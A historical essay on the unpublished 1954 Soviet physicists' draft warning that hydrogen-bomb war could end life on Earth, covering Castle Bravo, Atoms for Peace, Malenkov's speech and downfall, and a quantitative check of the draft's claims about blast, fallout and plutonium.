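# The 1954 Soviet physicists' warning that atomic war could end life on Earth

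## Who wrote the warning, and why in March 1954

In late March 1954 four leading scientists of the Soviet nuclear weapons project drafted a short article titled "The Danger of Atomic War and President Eisenhower's Proposal". They argued that the hydrogen bomb had made a large war a threat to all life on Earth. Their minister, Vyacheslav Malyshev, sent the article to the country's leaders on 1 April and suggested that they publish it. The leaders did not publish it, and the draft stayed in the files of the Communist Party's Central Committee. In 1994 Yuri Smirnov and the Cold War historian Vladislav Zubok printed excerpts in English in the bulletin of the Cold War International History Project, at the Woodrow Wilson Center in Washington. Smirnov had helped design the 50-megaton bomb (equivalent to 50 million tons of TNT) that the Soviet Union exploded in 1961.

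### The authors and their bomb

Igor Kurchatov had been scientific director of the Soviet atomic project since 1943. Abram Alikhanov had directed construction of the first Soviet heavy-water reactor, a type that can turn ordinary uranium into plutonium. Isaak Kikoin ran the work on separating uranium isotopes. Aleksandr Vinogradov was scientific director at Chelyabinsk-40, the plant that purified plutonium and made it into metal for weapons.

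Three of the four men were physicists. The fourth, Vinogradov, was a geochemist, though Smirnov and Zubok call them all physicists. He had joined the Academy of Sciences' laboratory for biogeochemical problems in 1928, and since 1947 he had directed the Academy's Vernadsky Institute of Geochemistry and Analytical Chemistry. His earlier work was on how chemical elements move through rock, soil and living things, which is closer than reactor physics to the question of what radioactive dust does after it lands. The published excerpts don't show whether he wrote the part of the draft on that question.

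Neither Yuli Khariton, who headed weapons design, nor Andrei Sakharov, whose ideas lay behind the Soviet hydrogen bomb, is on the list. Apart from Kurchatov, the authors worked on producing the explosive material. The historian David Holloway notes in the same issue of the Cold War International History Project bulletin that the project was so compartmentalised that very few people had a comprehensive view of it. These four were unusually well placed to know how fast the stock of explosive material was growing.

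In a fission weapon, a neutron splits a heavy nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium, freeing more neutrons that split more nuclei. Within about a millionth of a second, this chain reaction can release as much energy as thousands of tons of TNT. Natural uranium contains less than one per cent uranium-235 and next to no plutonium, so separation plants are needed to concentrate the first and reactors to produce the second. A fission bomb's power also has a practical limit, because too much fuel in one place begins to react too early.

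Fusion joins light nuclei, mainly heavy forms of hydrogen. This requires temperatures of tens of millions of degrees, which only a fission explosion can supply in a weapon. But fusion fuel cannot start a chain reaction on its own, however much of it is gathered in one place, so designers can keep adding more. A thermonuclear weapon, or hydrogen bomb, can therefore be far stronger than any bomb that relies on fission alone.

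Fission also produces radioactive fragments. Sakharov (1958) explained in *О радиоактивной опасности ядерных испытаний* ("On the Radioactive Danger of Nuclear Tests") that when a bomb explodes at ground level, these fragments settle on grains of soil that the blast has thrown into the air. The grains, known as fallout, then come down along the path of the wind in a strip hundreds of kilometres long and 20 to 40 kilometres wide. Sakharov wrote that everyone caught in that strip develops acute radiation sickness.

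The Soviet Union had tested its own thermonuclear device seven months before the draft, on 12 August 1953, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The design, Sakharov's "layer cake", set alternate layers of thermonuclear fuel and uranium-238 inside a fission bomb, according to Siegelbaum, in *Hydrogen Bomb*. The device exploded on a steel tower with a yield of about 400 kilotons (equivalent to 400,000 tons of TNT), roughly 25 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Whether it was a true hydrogen bomb is debatable. An American panel under the physicist Hans Bethe studied the debris and concluded that fusion supplied no more than 20 per cent of the yield, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Soviet Hydrogen Bomb Program* (2014). The Soviet side answered that a bomber could carry the weapon, which was not true of the much larger device the United States had set off in November 1952.

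*Nuclear powers' reaction to the US development and testing of thermonuclear weapons* (Belousov, Bueverov and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Soviet government approved work on a more powerful bomb in November 1953. The Soviet Union did not successfully test a bomb in the megaton range until 22 November 1955. So when Kurchatov and the others wrote in March 1954 about bombs with the force of many millions of tons of TNT, their only examples were American.

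### The leaders and what they taught

Joseph Stalin had died on 5 March 1953. The CIA noted in a study of the succession that outsiders commonly expected Georgy Malenkov to try to take Stalin's place. Malenkov became premier, but he had to share power with Nikita Khrushchev, who headed the party apparatus as First Secretary, and Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister and the most orthodox of the three. All three sat in the Presidium, the small body at the top of the party that had been called the Politburo until 1952.

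In June 1953 the trio and their colleagues had arrested a fourth leader, Lavrenty Beria, Stalin's police chief and the overseer of the bomb project. He was dead by the end of the year. At a plenum, or full meeting of the Central Committee, that July, the trio had the project's administrators speak against him. Malyshev said that Beria had signed important decisions on bomb design alone and hidden them from the government. Malyshev's deputy, Avraami Zavenyagin, added that Beria had decided by himself to test the hydrogen bomb. Smirnov and Zubok call this charge absurd, since the test was still weeks away and Beria's accusers were the ones who authorised it. Nuclear weapons had thus entered the succession struggle well before the four scientists wrote their article, and Malyshev, who would pass it to the leadership, had taken part.

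The article also conflicted with Soviet ideology, which followed Lenin in holding that capitalism bred wars and was bound to collapse. A third world war could bring about that collapse. In March 1954, TIME's *The Cold War* reported that Russians had heard for years that a new war would destroy the capitalist system and leave the Communist world standing. Military journals taught officers much the same. Belousov and colleagues found that these journals played down nuclear weapons, claiming they could not decide a war, in part to persuade soldiers that no superweapon could save capitalism. The press hardly used the words "hydrogen bomb" before August 1953, and *Pravda* reported that month's Soviet test in a brief item on its second page.

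Publishing an article that said nobody would survive such a war therefore meant contradicting the official account of how history would end. Malenkov had just come close to contradicting it himself in a speech on 12 March.

### Eisenhower's proposal

The draft's formal target was an American plan. In *Atoms for Peace*, his address to the United Nations on 8 December 1953, Eisenhower (1953) proposed that governments with nuclear programmes give part of their uranium and fissionable material to an international agency for civilian use. The plan would have required much less than a 1946 American scheme to place the world's uranium deposits under international ownership, which Moscow had rejected as an attack on sovereignty. It also placed no restrictions on the weapons themselves, and Soviet diplomats raised this at once. They agreed to talk but wanted the talks to cover an unconditional pledge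 never to use atomic or hydrogen weapons.

The matter was still open when the rebuttal came, nearly four months after the speech. On 19 March 1954 the State Department announced that it had given the Soviet ambassador a concrete plan for the pool, and the Federation of American Scientists' *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1954) judged that three months of procedural talks were giving way to talks on substance. The Federation had earlier described the Soviet reaction as an automatic rejection by propagandists followed by a considered official reply. This account contradicts Eisenhower's biographer Stephen Ambrose, whom Orlova (2024) quotes in *Голубь Курчатова* ("Kurchatov's Dove") as saying that the Russians gave no answer then or later. Orlova herself observes, more convincingly, that Soviet officials preferred not to mention the American initiative and avoided its slogan even when they took part in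 the conferences and the agency that came out of it.

The Soviet Union had its own peaceful nuclear work to publicize, and on 26 June 1954 it started what it called the world's first industrial nuclear power station. Three months earlier, the four scientists had objected to Eisenhower's proposed international pool of nuclear material, partly because power stations also make material for bombs.

### Castle Bravo

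The draft's urgency came from a test on 1 March 1954 at Bikini atoll in the Marshall Islands, where the United States exploded its first deliverable hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo. *Experiment in Annihilation*, a contemporary article, reported that the bomb's makers had expected a yield of four to six megatons and got about 14. The accepted figure is 15. The yield was higher than expected because the fuel held two kinds of lithium, and the designers had counted on only the lighter one to feed the reaction, but the heavier one fed it too.

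The fallout fell on about 7,000 square miles (18,000 square kilometres) of the Pacific. American forces evacuated hundreds of their own people and the inhabitants of nearby atolls. A Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, had been 80 to 90 miles away, according to Newsweek's *Where Now, World?* (1954). All 23 men aboard came home with radiation burns, and one later died. Japanese shoppers became afraid to buy tuna, and protests against further tests spread around the world. The Americans kept testing and set off an 11-megaton blast on 27 March. Four days later Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told reporters that one hydrogen bomb could destroy a city the size of New York.

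The Soviet authors were writing amid worldwide alarm, and they had read the same news as everyone else. Torres (2023) even argues in *A Fireball in the Marshall Islands* that Bravo, more than Hiroshima, was the moment when people became preoccupied with human extinction.

Bravo also helps to date the text, which is undated. It mentions the *Lucky Dragon*, a fishing boat that reached port only on 14 March, and says that Washington had by then twice announced hydrogen bomb explosions. Smirnov and Zubok conclude that it cannot have been finished before the very end of March. This is likely if the second explosion was the one on 27 March. The remark might instead refer to Bravo and the 1952 test, whose effects an American congressman had described publicly in February 1954, but the mention of the *Lucky Dragon* would still place the final version in the second half of March. Either way, that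 version took shape in about two weeks at most, though there may have been earlier ones.

### Malyshev's memorandum

Malyshev ran the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, the deliberately dull name of the ministry in charge of nuclear weapons. He was an industrial manager who had headed the tank industry during the war, and was now also a deputy premier under Malenkov. He had been concerned with the American bomb for some time, but in June 1953, as Belousov and colleagues recount, he had told Malenkov only that the United States had probably exploded a model of a hydrogen bomb the previous November, based on reports that put its power anywhere from 150,000 to several million tons of TNT.

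Malyshev sent Khrushchev the article with a covering memorandum dated 1 April 1954. He wrote that he had helped write the article and that Malenkov and Molotov also had copies. It therefore reached all three leaders as the joint work of a minister and four scientists. This does not quite fit the later picture of physicists confronting the politicians on their own. It is not known who first had the idea.

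Malyshev also did not want the authors' names on it. He proposed four other scientists as signatories, people "well known abroad and not related to our field". Aleksandr Nesmeyanov was a chemist and president of the Academy of Sciences. Aleksandr Oparin was a biochemist known internationally for his theory of the origin of life. Abram Ioffe was the elder statesman of Soviet physics, and Dmitri Skobeltsyn was a physicist whom Orlova calls the country's chief "diplomatic" one. Skobeltsyn's signature was a matter of state. In 1955 he avoided signing the manifesto in which Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and others warned of nuclear war, and Orlova describes the avoidance as controlled.

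"Not related to our field" was true only in a narrow sense. Most of the key scientists in the bomb project came from Leningrad, Holloway told the Nuclear Museum in an interview, and several, including Kurchatov, had worked at Ioffe's institute there. Foreign physicists would have known this. But neither Ioffe nor the other three held a post that would have confirmed to foreign readers who was building Soviet bombs, while a public article signed by Kurchatov, Alikhanov, Kikoin and Vinogradov might have confirmed it.

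The choice of names suggests that Malyshev had foreign readers in mind. Oparin's signature would have added nothing to a private warning to the Presidium, which would have carried more authority coming from the people who made the weapons. Fame abroad mattered only if foreigners were to read the article, and its title presented it as a Soviet answer to an American president. Smirnov and Zubok describe the text as a classified report in the form of a draft article, addressed to the Soviet political leaders. It was meant for them too, since they had to read and approve it before it could be published. The draft is imperfect evidence of what the four believed in private, because they wrote it with a minister, for other men to sign, as part of a public dispute with Washington. This doesn't make their alarm insincere, but they chose their words for effect as well as accuracy.

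The text was in Moscow when Smirnov and Zubok used it, at the Center for Storage of Contemporary Documentation, which kept the Central Committee's papers from 1952 onwards. They cite it as fond 5, opis 30, delo 126 (collection, inventory and file), from page 38. The passages they cite fall between pages 39 and 44, so the article was short. They printed only extracts, several of them with cuts.

Smirnov and Zubok had no document to cite for the refusal to publish, and could only presume that it came from Khrushchev, Molotov or both. The location of Malyshev's memorandum, in fond 5, helps explain this gap. The historian Mark Kramer wrote in the Cold War International History Project bulletin that papers in fond 5 mostly record what went into Soviet decisions, as the memorandum does, and seldom how the top leaders reached them.

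## What the draft argued, and how far its science holds

Kurchatov and his co-authors begin with the size of the new bombs, writing that thermonuclear reactions let designers increase a bomb's energy "practically to an unlimited extent". Soviet physicists later proved them right. The 50-megaton device tested in 1961 would have yielded 100 megatons with a full load of fuel. Smirnov and his fellow designer Viktor Adamsky wrote in the Cold War International History Project bulletin that the test confirmed that a device "of any power, however large" was possible. Such bombs are harder to deliver than to build. The 1961 device weighed more than 20 tons, stuck out of the bomber that carried it, and never became a weapon.

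The physicists also wrote that one or two hydrogen bombs had about the power of all the explosives both sides used in the Second World War. If anything, this understated the power of such bombs. Adamsky and Smirnov put the 50-megaton explosion at ten times the wartime total, which makes that total about 5 megatons, a third of Castle Bravo's yield.

### Blast and defence

One such bomb, according to the draft, would destroy all residential buildings within 10 to 15 kilometres. A simple rule tests the figure. A blast spreads its energy through a volume of air, and volume grows with the cube of the radius. The distance at which a bomb flattens houses therefore grows only with the cube root of its yield:

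distance₂ = distance₁ × (yield₂ ÷ yield₁)^(1/3)

The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons and destroyed nearly all the houses within about 1.6 kilometres. Blast radius grows with the cube root of yield, so a bomb 1,000 times as strong, like Bravo, would flatten similar houses 10 times as far out, to about 16 kilometres. By the same rule, a radius of 10 to 15 kilometres requires a bomb of roughly 4 to 12 megatons, which fits the physicists' remark that yields had reached "many millions of tons". Their claim is sound for houses, but they went too far in extending it to every structure above ground, since some concrete-framed buildings near the centre of Hiroshima stayed standing.

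The same rule makes very large bombs inefficient. A thousandfold increase in yield multiplies the radius of destruction by 10 and the area destroyed by 100, so an attacker destroys more with several medium-sized bombs than with one very large bomb with the same total yield.

The authors called defence "practically impossible". The extracts that Smirnov and Zubok printed don't explain why, but one reason can be shown with a simple calculation. Suppose a defender shoots down nine out of ten bombers, far more than air forces usually managed in the Second World War. If ten bombers attack a city, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. A city could survive an attack by one bomber carrying ordinary bombs, but a single hydrogen bomb would destroy it.

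The claim is weaker for people than for cities. Shelter and evacuation can save many people outside the blast area because radiation from fresh fallout fades quickly. It drops about tenfold for every sevenfold increase in the fallout's age, so after two days it is about a hundredth of its level one hour after the explosion.

### Fallout from the existing stocks

The second danger in the draft was "poisoning the atmosphere and the surface of the globe". Wind would carry radioactive material around the world, and rain, snow and dust would bring it down. Fallout does spread this way, but the material that travels farthest also has the most time to decay and thin out.

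How far fallout travels depends largely on the height of the explosion. The United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) reconstructed the fallout from every atmospheric test in *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation* (2000). For a bomb that explodes on the ground, the committee assumed that half of the less volatile debris lands near the site and another quarter lands within several thousand kilometres downwind. A bomb that explodes high enough leaves almost no local fallout, and all its debris spreads widely. By the committee's formula, that height is about 2.6 kilometres for a bomb of Bravo's size. Debris from large bombs also rises into the stratosphere, above the rain, where it can stay for months or years.

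The draft stated that, according to calculations, a war that used up the existing stocks would create radiation harmful to people and plants over "a significant part of the Earth's surface". Later atmospheric testing allows a partial check of this claim. The American stockpile totalled about 73 megatons at the end of 1953, according to figures the US Department of Energy later declassified, and the Soviet one was far smaller. Between 1945 and 1980 the nuclear powers carried out 543 atmospheric tests with a combined yield of 440 megatons. UNSCEAR attributes 189 megatons of that to fission, the main source of fallout. The tests therefore released more than twice as much fission debris as the whole American stockpile of 1953 could have, and they did not make a significant part of the planet dangerous to live in.

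The comparison somewhat understates the harm the bombs would do in a war. The tests took place over 35 years, most of them far from cities, while the explosions in a war would come within days and among people. The word "harmful" is also ambiguous. The claim was right if it meant a small added risk of illness for very many people, but the stocks of early 1954 were much too small to cause radiation sickness across continents.

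### One hundred hydrogen bombs

The draft's boldest claim was that in just a few years, stocks of atomic explosives would be large enough to make life impossible "over the whole globe", and that about one hundred hydrogen bombs would have the same effect. The printed extracts include neither the calculation behind this claim nor the yield of the hundred bombs. It is reasonable to assume that each had the yield of Bravo, the largest explosion anyone had set off by then, which gives a total of 1,500 megatons.

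Bravo's heavy fallout covered about 7,000 square miles near the explosion. One hundred such areas, without overlap, would cover 700,000 square miles (1.8 million square kilometres), a little less than Mexico and about 1.2 per cent of the world's land. This figure excludes the weaker contamination farther away. At 100 people per square kilometre, an ordinary density for much of Europe, those areas would contain 180 million people. Heavy fallout could therefore cause one of the worst disasters in history while missing nearly 99 per cent of the world's land.

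The doses from nuclear tests are useful for assessing the separate question of worldwide fallout. In *The Long-Term Global Health Burden from Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions* (2022), the physicist Frank von Hippel cites UNSCEAR's estimate that fission products from all the tests gave humanity a combined dose of 4 million person-sieverts. A sievert measures radiation dose by its expected harm, and person-sieverts add up the doses of everyone exposed. The average was about 0.00125 sieverts for each of the 3.2 billion people alive in 1963.

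Now scale that up to the hundred bombs, and assume in the draft's favour that all 1,500 megatons come from fission. The average dose is then:

0.00125 × (1,500 ÷ 189) ≈ 0.01 sieverts

A lethal dose is about 6 sieverts, about 600 times as much. For one hundred bombs to give everyone that dose in this way, each would need about 9,000 megatons of fission. This estimate is crude because it averages over people who would receive very different doses and excludes the heavy fallout near the explosions, but a factor of 600 leaves room for large errors.

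The third test is Sakharov's study of the effects of "clean" bombs, which rely almost wholly on fusion and so produce little fission debris. Kurchatov suggested the study in 1957. *Radioactive Carbon from Nuclear Explosions and Nonthreshold Biological Effects* (Sakharov, 1958) showed that even clean bombs cause lasting harm. Their neutrons turn nitrogen in the air into carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon that plants absorb and people eat. It decays so slowly that the harm is spread over some 8,000 years.

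Sakharov estimated that each megaton would add 0.00075 roentgens per person (a hundred roentgens is roughly one sievert) over that whole period. He assumed a future population of 30 billion and three serious illnesses for every 10,000 roentgens received, counting hereditary disease, cancer and other damage. Multiplying the three figures gives nearly 7,000 victims per megaton. Strontium and caesium from fission raised his total to about 10,000.

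At that rate, 1,500 megatons would eventually harm 15 million people. Von Hippel found that the estimate still holds up well. Sakharov assumed a population three times as large as UNSCEAR does, but he also underestimated the risk of cancer, and the two errors roughly cancel. Modern figures give 1.3 to 5.2 million serious illnesses from the carbon-14 produced by all 440 megatons of nuclear tests, or about 4 to 18 million for the hundred bombs' 1,500 megatons. None of these totals includes people killed by blast, fire or radiation sickness. They also depend on the assumption that harm is proportional to dose even at tiny doses.

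The draft's claim fails all three tests by a wide margin. The claim about all life fails by more than the claim about humanity, because many insects survive doses many times higher than those that would kill a person, some bacteria survive about a thousand times a lethal human dose, and fallout would barely reach organisms in the deep sea. Still, people who knew the bombs well continued to think that fallout could threaten everyone. In the same 1958 paper, Sakharov wrote that a thermonuclear war could expose all of humanity to a lethal dose, though he gave no calculation.

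The physicists were much more accurate about how fast the stocks would grow. According to the Department of Energy's figures, the American stockpile reached about 20,500 megatons in 1960, enough for nearly 1,400 Bravos. Again laid side by side, their areas of heavy fallout would have covered about a sixth of the world's land. The warning about a significant part of the Earth's surface was premature in 1954 but reasonable six years later.

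### What Western scientists had already said

American physicists had made similar claims four years earlier, before anyone had built a hydrogen bomb. TIME reported on two radio discussions in early 1950. In the first, Harrison Brown of the University of Chicago said a line of hydrogen bombs across Europe could destroy all life in a strip 1,500 miles wide, from Leningrad to Odessa, and 3,000 miles deep. In the second, Leo Szilard said 50 tons of neutrons from hydrogen fusion could surround the Earth with enough radioactive dust to kill everyone. Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, who also took part in the second discussion, were more moderate but broadly agreed.

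Szilard's figure allows a comparison of the two warnings. According to Sakharov, a bomb releases about 2.25 × 10²⁶ neutrons per megaton, which weigh a little under 400 grams. Producing fifty tons of neutrons would therefore take roughly 130,000 megatons, nearly ninety times the yield of one hundred Bravos. Sakharov's figure is for bombs fuelled with a lithium compound. Bombs that burn liquid deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, release many more neutrons for the same energy, so the difference would be smaller for them but would remain. The Soviet draft thus set a much lower threshold for the end of life than the most alarming American estimate, and the extracts do not mention adding any material to the bombs to make them more radioactive.

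Other physicists objected to the broadcasts at once. They told TIME that winds are too irregular to carry a deadly cloud across a chosen continent, and that a cloud large enough to cover one would be too thin to do much harm. They were partly wrong, since Bravo injured people well over a hundred kilometres away. But their point about dilution holds on the scale of continents, and it applies equally to the draft's hundred bombs.

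In a speech that TIME reported, David Lilienthal, the former chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, attacked a "new Cult of Doom." He argued that such talk left Americans feeling helpless and did nothing to deter the rulers of Russia. His objection had little to do with whether the predictions were true. Bethe and Seitz had complained that secrecy kept the public from learning the facts, and had insisted that people should be told if the world ever became able to destroy itself.

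The idea in the draft was already familiar in the West when Kurchatov and his colleagues wrote it. John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, told the United Nations in September 1953 that scientists had found means which, if developed, could wipe life off the planet. Newsweek wrote in its issue dated 29 March 1954 that science had devised "the means of man's total destruction". The draft differed in who was making the claim, whom they were addressing, and the number they attached to it.

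### Nuclear winter

Neither the printed extracts nor TIME's account of the broadcasts mentions smoke. In 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues argued that smoke might do more damage worldwide than fallout. In their theory, known as nuclear winter, explosions over cities start huge fires that send up soot. If the soot stays in the lower atmosphere, rain washes most of it out within days or weeks. If the heat carries it into the stratosphere, it can remain there for years, blocking sunlight, cooling the ground, reducing rainfall and damaging the ozone layer. Harvests then fail even in countries that were not bombed.

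The research overview *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system* describes cooling that begins within weeks, is most severe two or three years after the war, and affects both hemispheres. Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that a war between the United States and Russia could kill 360 million people directly and starve more than 5 billion. This supports the draft's claim that neutral countries could not escape the effects of a nuclear war. Most of humanity would die under this estimate, but many people would survive, and the study does not predict human extinction or the end of all life.

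Xia and colleagues' total depends on how much soot reaches the stratosphere, and that is where the main disagreement lies. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, describes scientists as divided. Congress had asked for an independent review in 2021, and the result was the US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). Its committee found large gaps at nearly every step from the explosion to the harvest:

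- Researchers have poor data on how much burnable material modern cities contain, and past city fires may be a bad guide to future ones.
- A blast can put out flames or start new fires in the rubble, and nobody knows well how rubble burns.
- Existing models often cannot predict how high the smoke will rise, or how much of it rain will remove on the way.

Many earlier studies also assumed a war with tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, more than the world now has. The National Academies committee proposed four scenarios for future work, with 2,000, 400, 150 and one warhead, and judged that a country would more plausibly use around half of its arsenal than all of it. It did no modelling and did not say how many people would die in any scenario, so its study neither confirms nor refutes the estimate of 5 billion deaths.

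It also left out radioactive fallout, the main danger in the 1954 draft, because fallout was outside its mandate. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted to create an independent panel of 21 scientists to make a broader assessment of the effects of nuclear war, from the local to the planetary scale. The panel's final report is due in 2027.

### Power stations, plutonium and the ban

The last part of the article argued against Atoms for Peace on the grounds that a power station could also be an "industrial and sufficiently cheap way" to make explosives for atomic and hydrogen bombs. Uranium-238, which makes up most of a reactor's fuel, absorbs neutrons while the reactor runs, and some of it turns into plutonium, which can be used in bombs.

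In the English translation, the draft's example has a 10,000-kilowatt station producing 130 to 200 kilograms of plutonium a year, which is almost ten times too high. A reactor of this kind typically makes about one gram of plutonium for each megawatt of heat sustained for a day. Early power stations turned between a sixth and a quarter of their heat into electricity, so 10,000 kilowatts (10 megawatts) of electricity required 40 to 60 megawatts of heat. A year at full power would therefore produce about 15 to 22 kilograms of plutonium.

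Someone probably misplaced a zero, most likely in the figure for the station's size. The physicists wrote that the year's plutonium would be enough for "dozens" of bombs. The Nagasaki bomb used about 6 kilograms, so 130 to 200 kilograms would make roughly 20 to 30 bombs, whereas 15 to 22 kilograms would make two or three. With a station of 100,000 kilowatts, all the numbers agree. Only the Russian typescript can show whether the error was in the original or was introduced later.

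The argument holds despite the error, because even two or three bombs a year from one small station would matter. It omits some difficulties. A government first has to separate the plutonium chemically from intensely radioactive fuel, and the long time fuel normally spends in a power reactor makes its plutonium harder to use in a weapon. International inspectors can also check whether plutonium is being diverted to weapons. But the basic worry was justified. In 1974 India tested its first nuclear explosive, made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

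This was the part of the draft that was clearly used later. According to Smirnov and Zubok, following Holloway, the scientists' objections went into the formal rejection of Eisenhower's plan that Molotov gave Dulles later that spring.

The four scientists called for a "complete ban on the military utilization of atomic energy". Smirnov and Zubok call this in essence a pacifist position, which describes the scientists' reasoning better than their demand, because Soviet diplomats had been calling for a ban on atomic weapons since 1946, when only the United States had any. The diplomats had presented a ban as a way to restrain an aggressor, but the scientists wanted it to keep everyone alive, including Soviet citizens. In the printed extracts, they do not say how each side would check that the other had destroyed its bombs, a question that had deadlocked East and West for eight years.

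## Malenkov's speech, the suppressed article and its effect on Soviet policy

On 12 March 1954 Malenkov told a meeting of voters that a new world war fought with modern weapons would mean the end of world civilization. *Pravda* and *Izvestia* printed the speech the next day. The four scientists finished their article later that month, so the final version cannot have prompted the speech.

In the Cold War International History Project bulletin, Smirnov and Zubok conjecture that Malyshev or Kurchatov had probably told Malenkov the substance of the article before his speech. This is plausible, since Malyshev already reported to Malenkov on nuclear tests. But they cite no record of such a conversation, and Malenkov had plenty of other sources.

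*MAD, not Marx* (Craig and Radchenko, 2018), a study of Khrushchev based on Russian archives, describes information Malenkov received about nuclear weapons in 1953. That April the American magazine *Look* published "How Hellish is the H-bomb?", which described how radiation from a hydrogen bomb dropped in the middle of the Pacific could drift to the United States and kill millions. Soviet officials classified the text as top secret and circulated it to 23 leaders, Malenkov first among them. In July Malenkov ordered a study of how to protect the population in a nuclear war, and in August he received a report on the destruction caused by the Soviet thermonuclear test.

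In his Atoms for Peace speech, Eisenhower had warned of "the probability of civilization destroyed". Malenkov's wording is closer to that phrase than to the references to the end of all life in the printed extracts of the draft. News that the Bravo test had forced unplanned evacuations broke on 11 March, the day before Malenkov spoke.

The speech may even have influenced the article. Craig and Radchenko, citing a book by Khrushchev's son Sergei, write that the speech displeased Khrushchev, who pursued the matter and then received the scientists' article. If they are right, the article was partly an answer to Khrushchev's questions. But an article sent to three leaders and meant for publication would have been an odd way to brief one man. More likely, Malenkov and the scientists were reacting separately to the same American tests.

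It is also unclear how much Malenkov meant by the remark. Smirnov and Zubok write that he and the physicists both saw a need for a profound change of policy, but one sentence of an election speech is weak evidence that he did. Malenkov later told his colleagues that he had overlooked the phrase and that they had seen the text in advance.

### The retraction

Malenkov reversed himself within seven weeks and returned to the old doctrine. In a speech that *Izvestia* printed on 27 April, he said that if the West attacked with atomic weapons, the Soviet Union would crush it with the same weapons and the capitalist system would collapse.

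Smirnov and Zubok presume that Khrushchev, Molotov or both vetoed the scientists' article. A veto would be consistent with what Khrushchev and Molotov said the following year about Malenkov's speech. Malenkov had little reason to press for publication after his retraction, because the article would have contradicted his new position.

Smirnov and Zubok also wrote that Khrushchev and Molotov had sharply criticised Malenkov at a Central Committee plenum in April 1954, whose records were still closed. That plenum now seems not to have taken place. The Moscow archive received the plenum files in October 1995, and Mark Kramer listed them in a later issue of the Cold War International History Project bulletin. His list of 51 plenums between 1941 and 1966 shows none between the one that ended on 2 March 1954 and the one that began on 21 June.

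Any rebuke in April probably came in the Presidium. Most notes of its meetings were still closed when Kramer wrote in late 1997. Russian editors began publishing them in 2003. Craig and Radchenko use them for later debates but cite no record of a rebuke in their account of spring 1954. Historians can therefore still only guess how Malenkov's colleagues got him to retract.

### The case against Malenkov

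The sentence about civilization came up again on 31 January 1955, when a plenum voted to remove Malenkov as premier. Kramer warns that the leaders stage-managed these meetings and agreed on the results beforehand. Some draft resolutions contained the words "adopted unanimously" days before the vote. The speeches therefore show which arguments the leaders expected to persuade a party audience, but they are weaker evidence of what the leaders believed.

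The Wilson Center's *Central Committee Plenum of the CPSU Ninth Session, Morning* (1955), a translated transcript of the debate, contains both main attacks. Khrushchev called the statement theoretically incorrect but focused on its effect on other communists, complaining that foreigners had quoted it and that comrades had taken it for the Central Committee's line.

Molotov attacked the idea itself. He said Marx had predicted that capitalism would crash and communism would triumph, so a communist who thought a war could end civilization had his head on "the opposite part of the body". The audience laughed. He added that "no science, no political considerations" could justify such a statement. In another passage, which Smirnov and Zubok quote, he asked why anyone should build socialism if everybody was going to die, and said it would be better to supply people with coffins.

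Molotov had received the scientists' article ten months earlier and had used its objections to Atoms for Peace in his reply to Dulles. He accepted the scientists' claim that power stations could make material for bombs, but not their claim that the bombs could kill everyone. He gave no technical reason for accepting one and not the other. In the translated excerpts, nobody disputes the power of the bombs or the danger of fallout.

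Molotov also revealed that the leaders, who would not let Soviet physicists publish their warning, had published a similar one by the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a communist. Molotov called Joliot-Curie's words about "the destruction of humankind" gibberish, but said that the leadership had published them to avoid embarrassing him. Ten days before the plenum, the international communist newspaper had carried a speech in which the Italian party leader, Palmiro Togliatti, said much the same as Joliot-Curie.

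On 8 February, Khrushchev read the plenum's decree to the Communist members of the Supreme Soviet, the country's parliament. The Wilson Center's *Transcript of a Meeting of the Party group* (1955) includes the text. In the decree, the Central Committee declared that talk of the end of civilization could lead people to stop resisting the aggressors' plans, which would help imperialists who were "counting on intimidating people with atomic blackmail". Khrushchev added that such a catchphrase could only "demobilize people".

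The events of 1954 are evidence against the claim that fear makes people passive, which is similar to what Lilienthal had said about frightened Americans in 1950. Holloway writes in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* that shock at the thermonuclear tests gave a powerful push to anti-nuclear movements in the United States, Europe and Asia. Those movements wanted to stop American tests, which suited Moscow very well.

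The worry about blackmail is harder to dismiss, because in 1954 the Soviet Union had far fewer bombs than the United States. If a government announces that it could not survive a war, its opponent may conclude that it will give in to threats. But Malenkov had said that war would ruin both sides. If American leaders believed that too, they had as much reason to back down as Soviet leaders did. The danger was that only one side would believe it. The risk of blackmail was a reason to keep quiet in public, but it has no bearing on whether the warning was true.

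Malenkov did not fall because of one sentence. The Central Committee also accused him of:

- running the government badly and neglecting agriculture
- courting popularity by promising more consumer goods
- letting Beria control him, and sharing moral responsibility for the "Leningrad affair", a purge in which Stalin's police had senior officials shot
- supporting Beria's proposal to give up socialism in East Germany.

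Malenkov accepted the whole decree, but in his public letter of resignation he wrote only about his inexperience and the state of agriculture, not the remark about civilization. The CIA's *From the January Plenum to the July Plenum (1955)* (1958) attributed his fall to the power struggle, economic disappointments and the coming rearmament of West Germany. It mentioned the March speech only in passing, as a sign that he was more cautious than Khrushchev. He kept his seat in the Presidium and became minister of electric power stations. His rivals seem to have found the remark useful against him, but they probably did not remove him because of it.

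### Khrushchev's change of view

By early 1956 Khrushchev was saying much of what he had condemned in Malenkov. The best evidence that the article helped persuade him is a book by his son Sergei. In Sergei's account, which Craig and Radchenko repeat, the article surprised Khrushchev so much that he called Kurchatov for an explanation, and Kurchatov told him that it understated the effects of a nuclear war. Sergei was 18 at the time of the call, and the edition Craig and Radchenko cite dates from 2010, more than half a century later.

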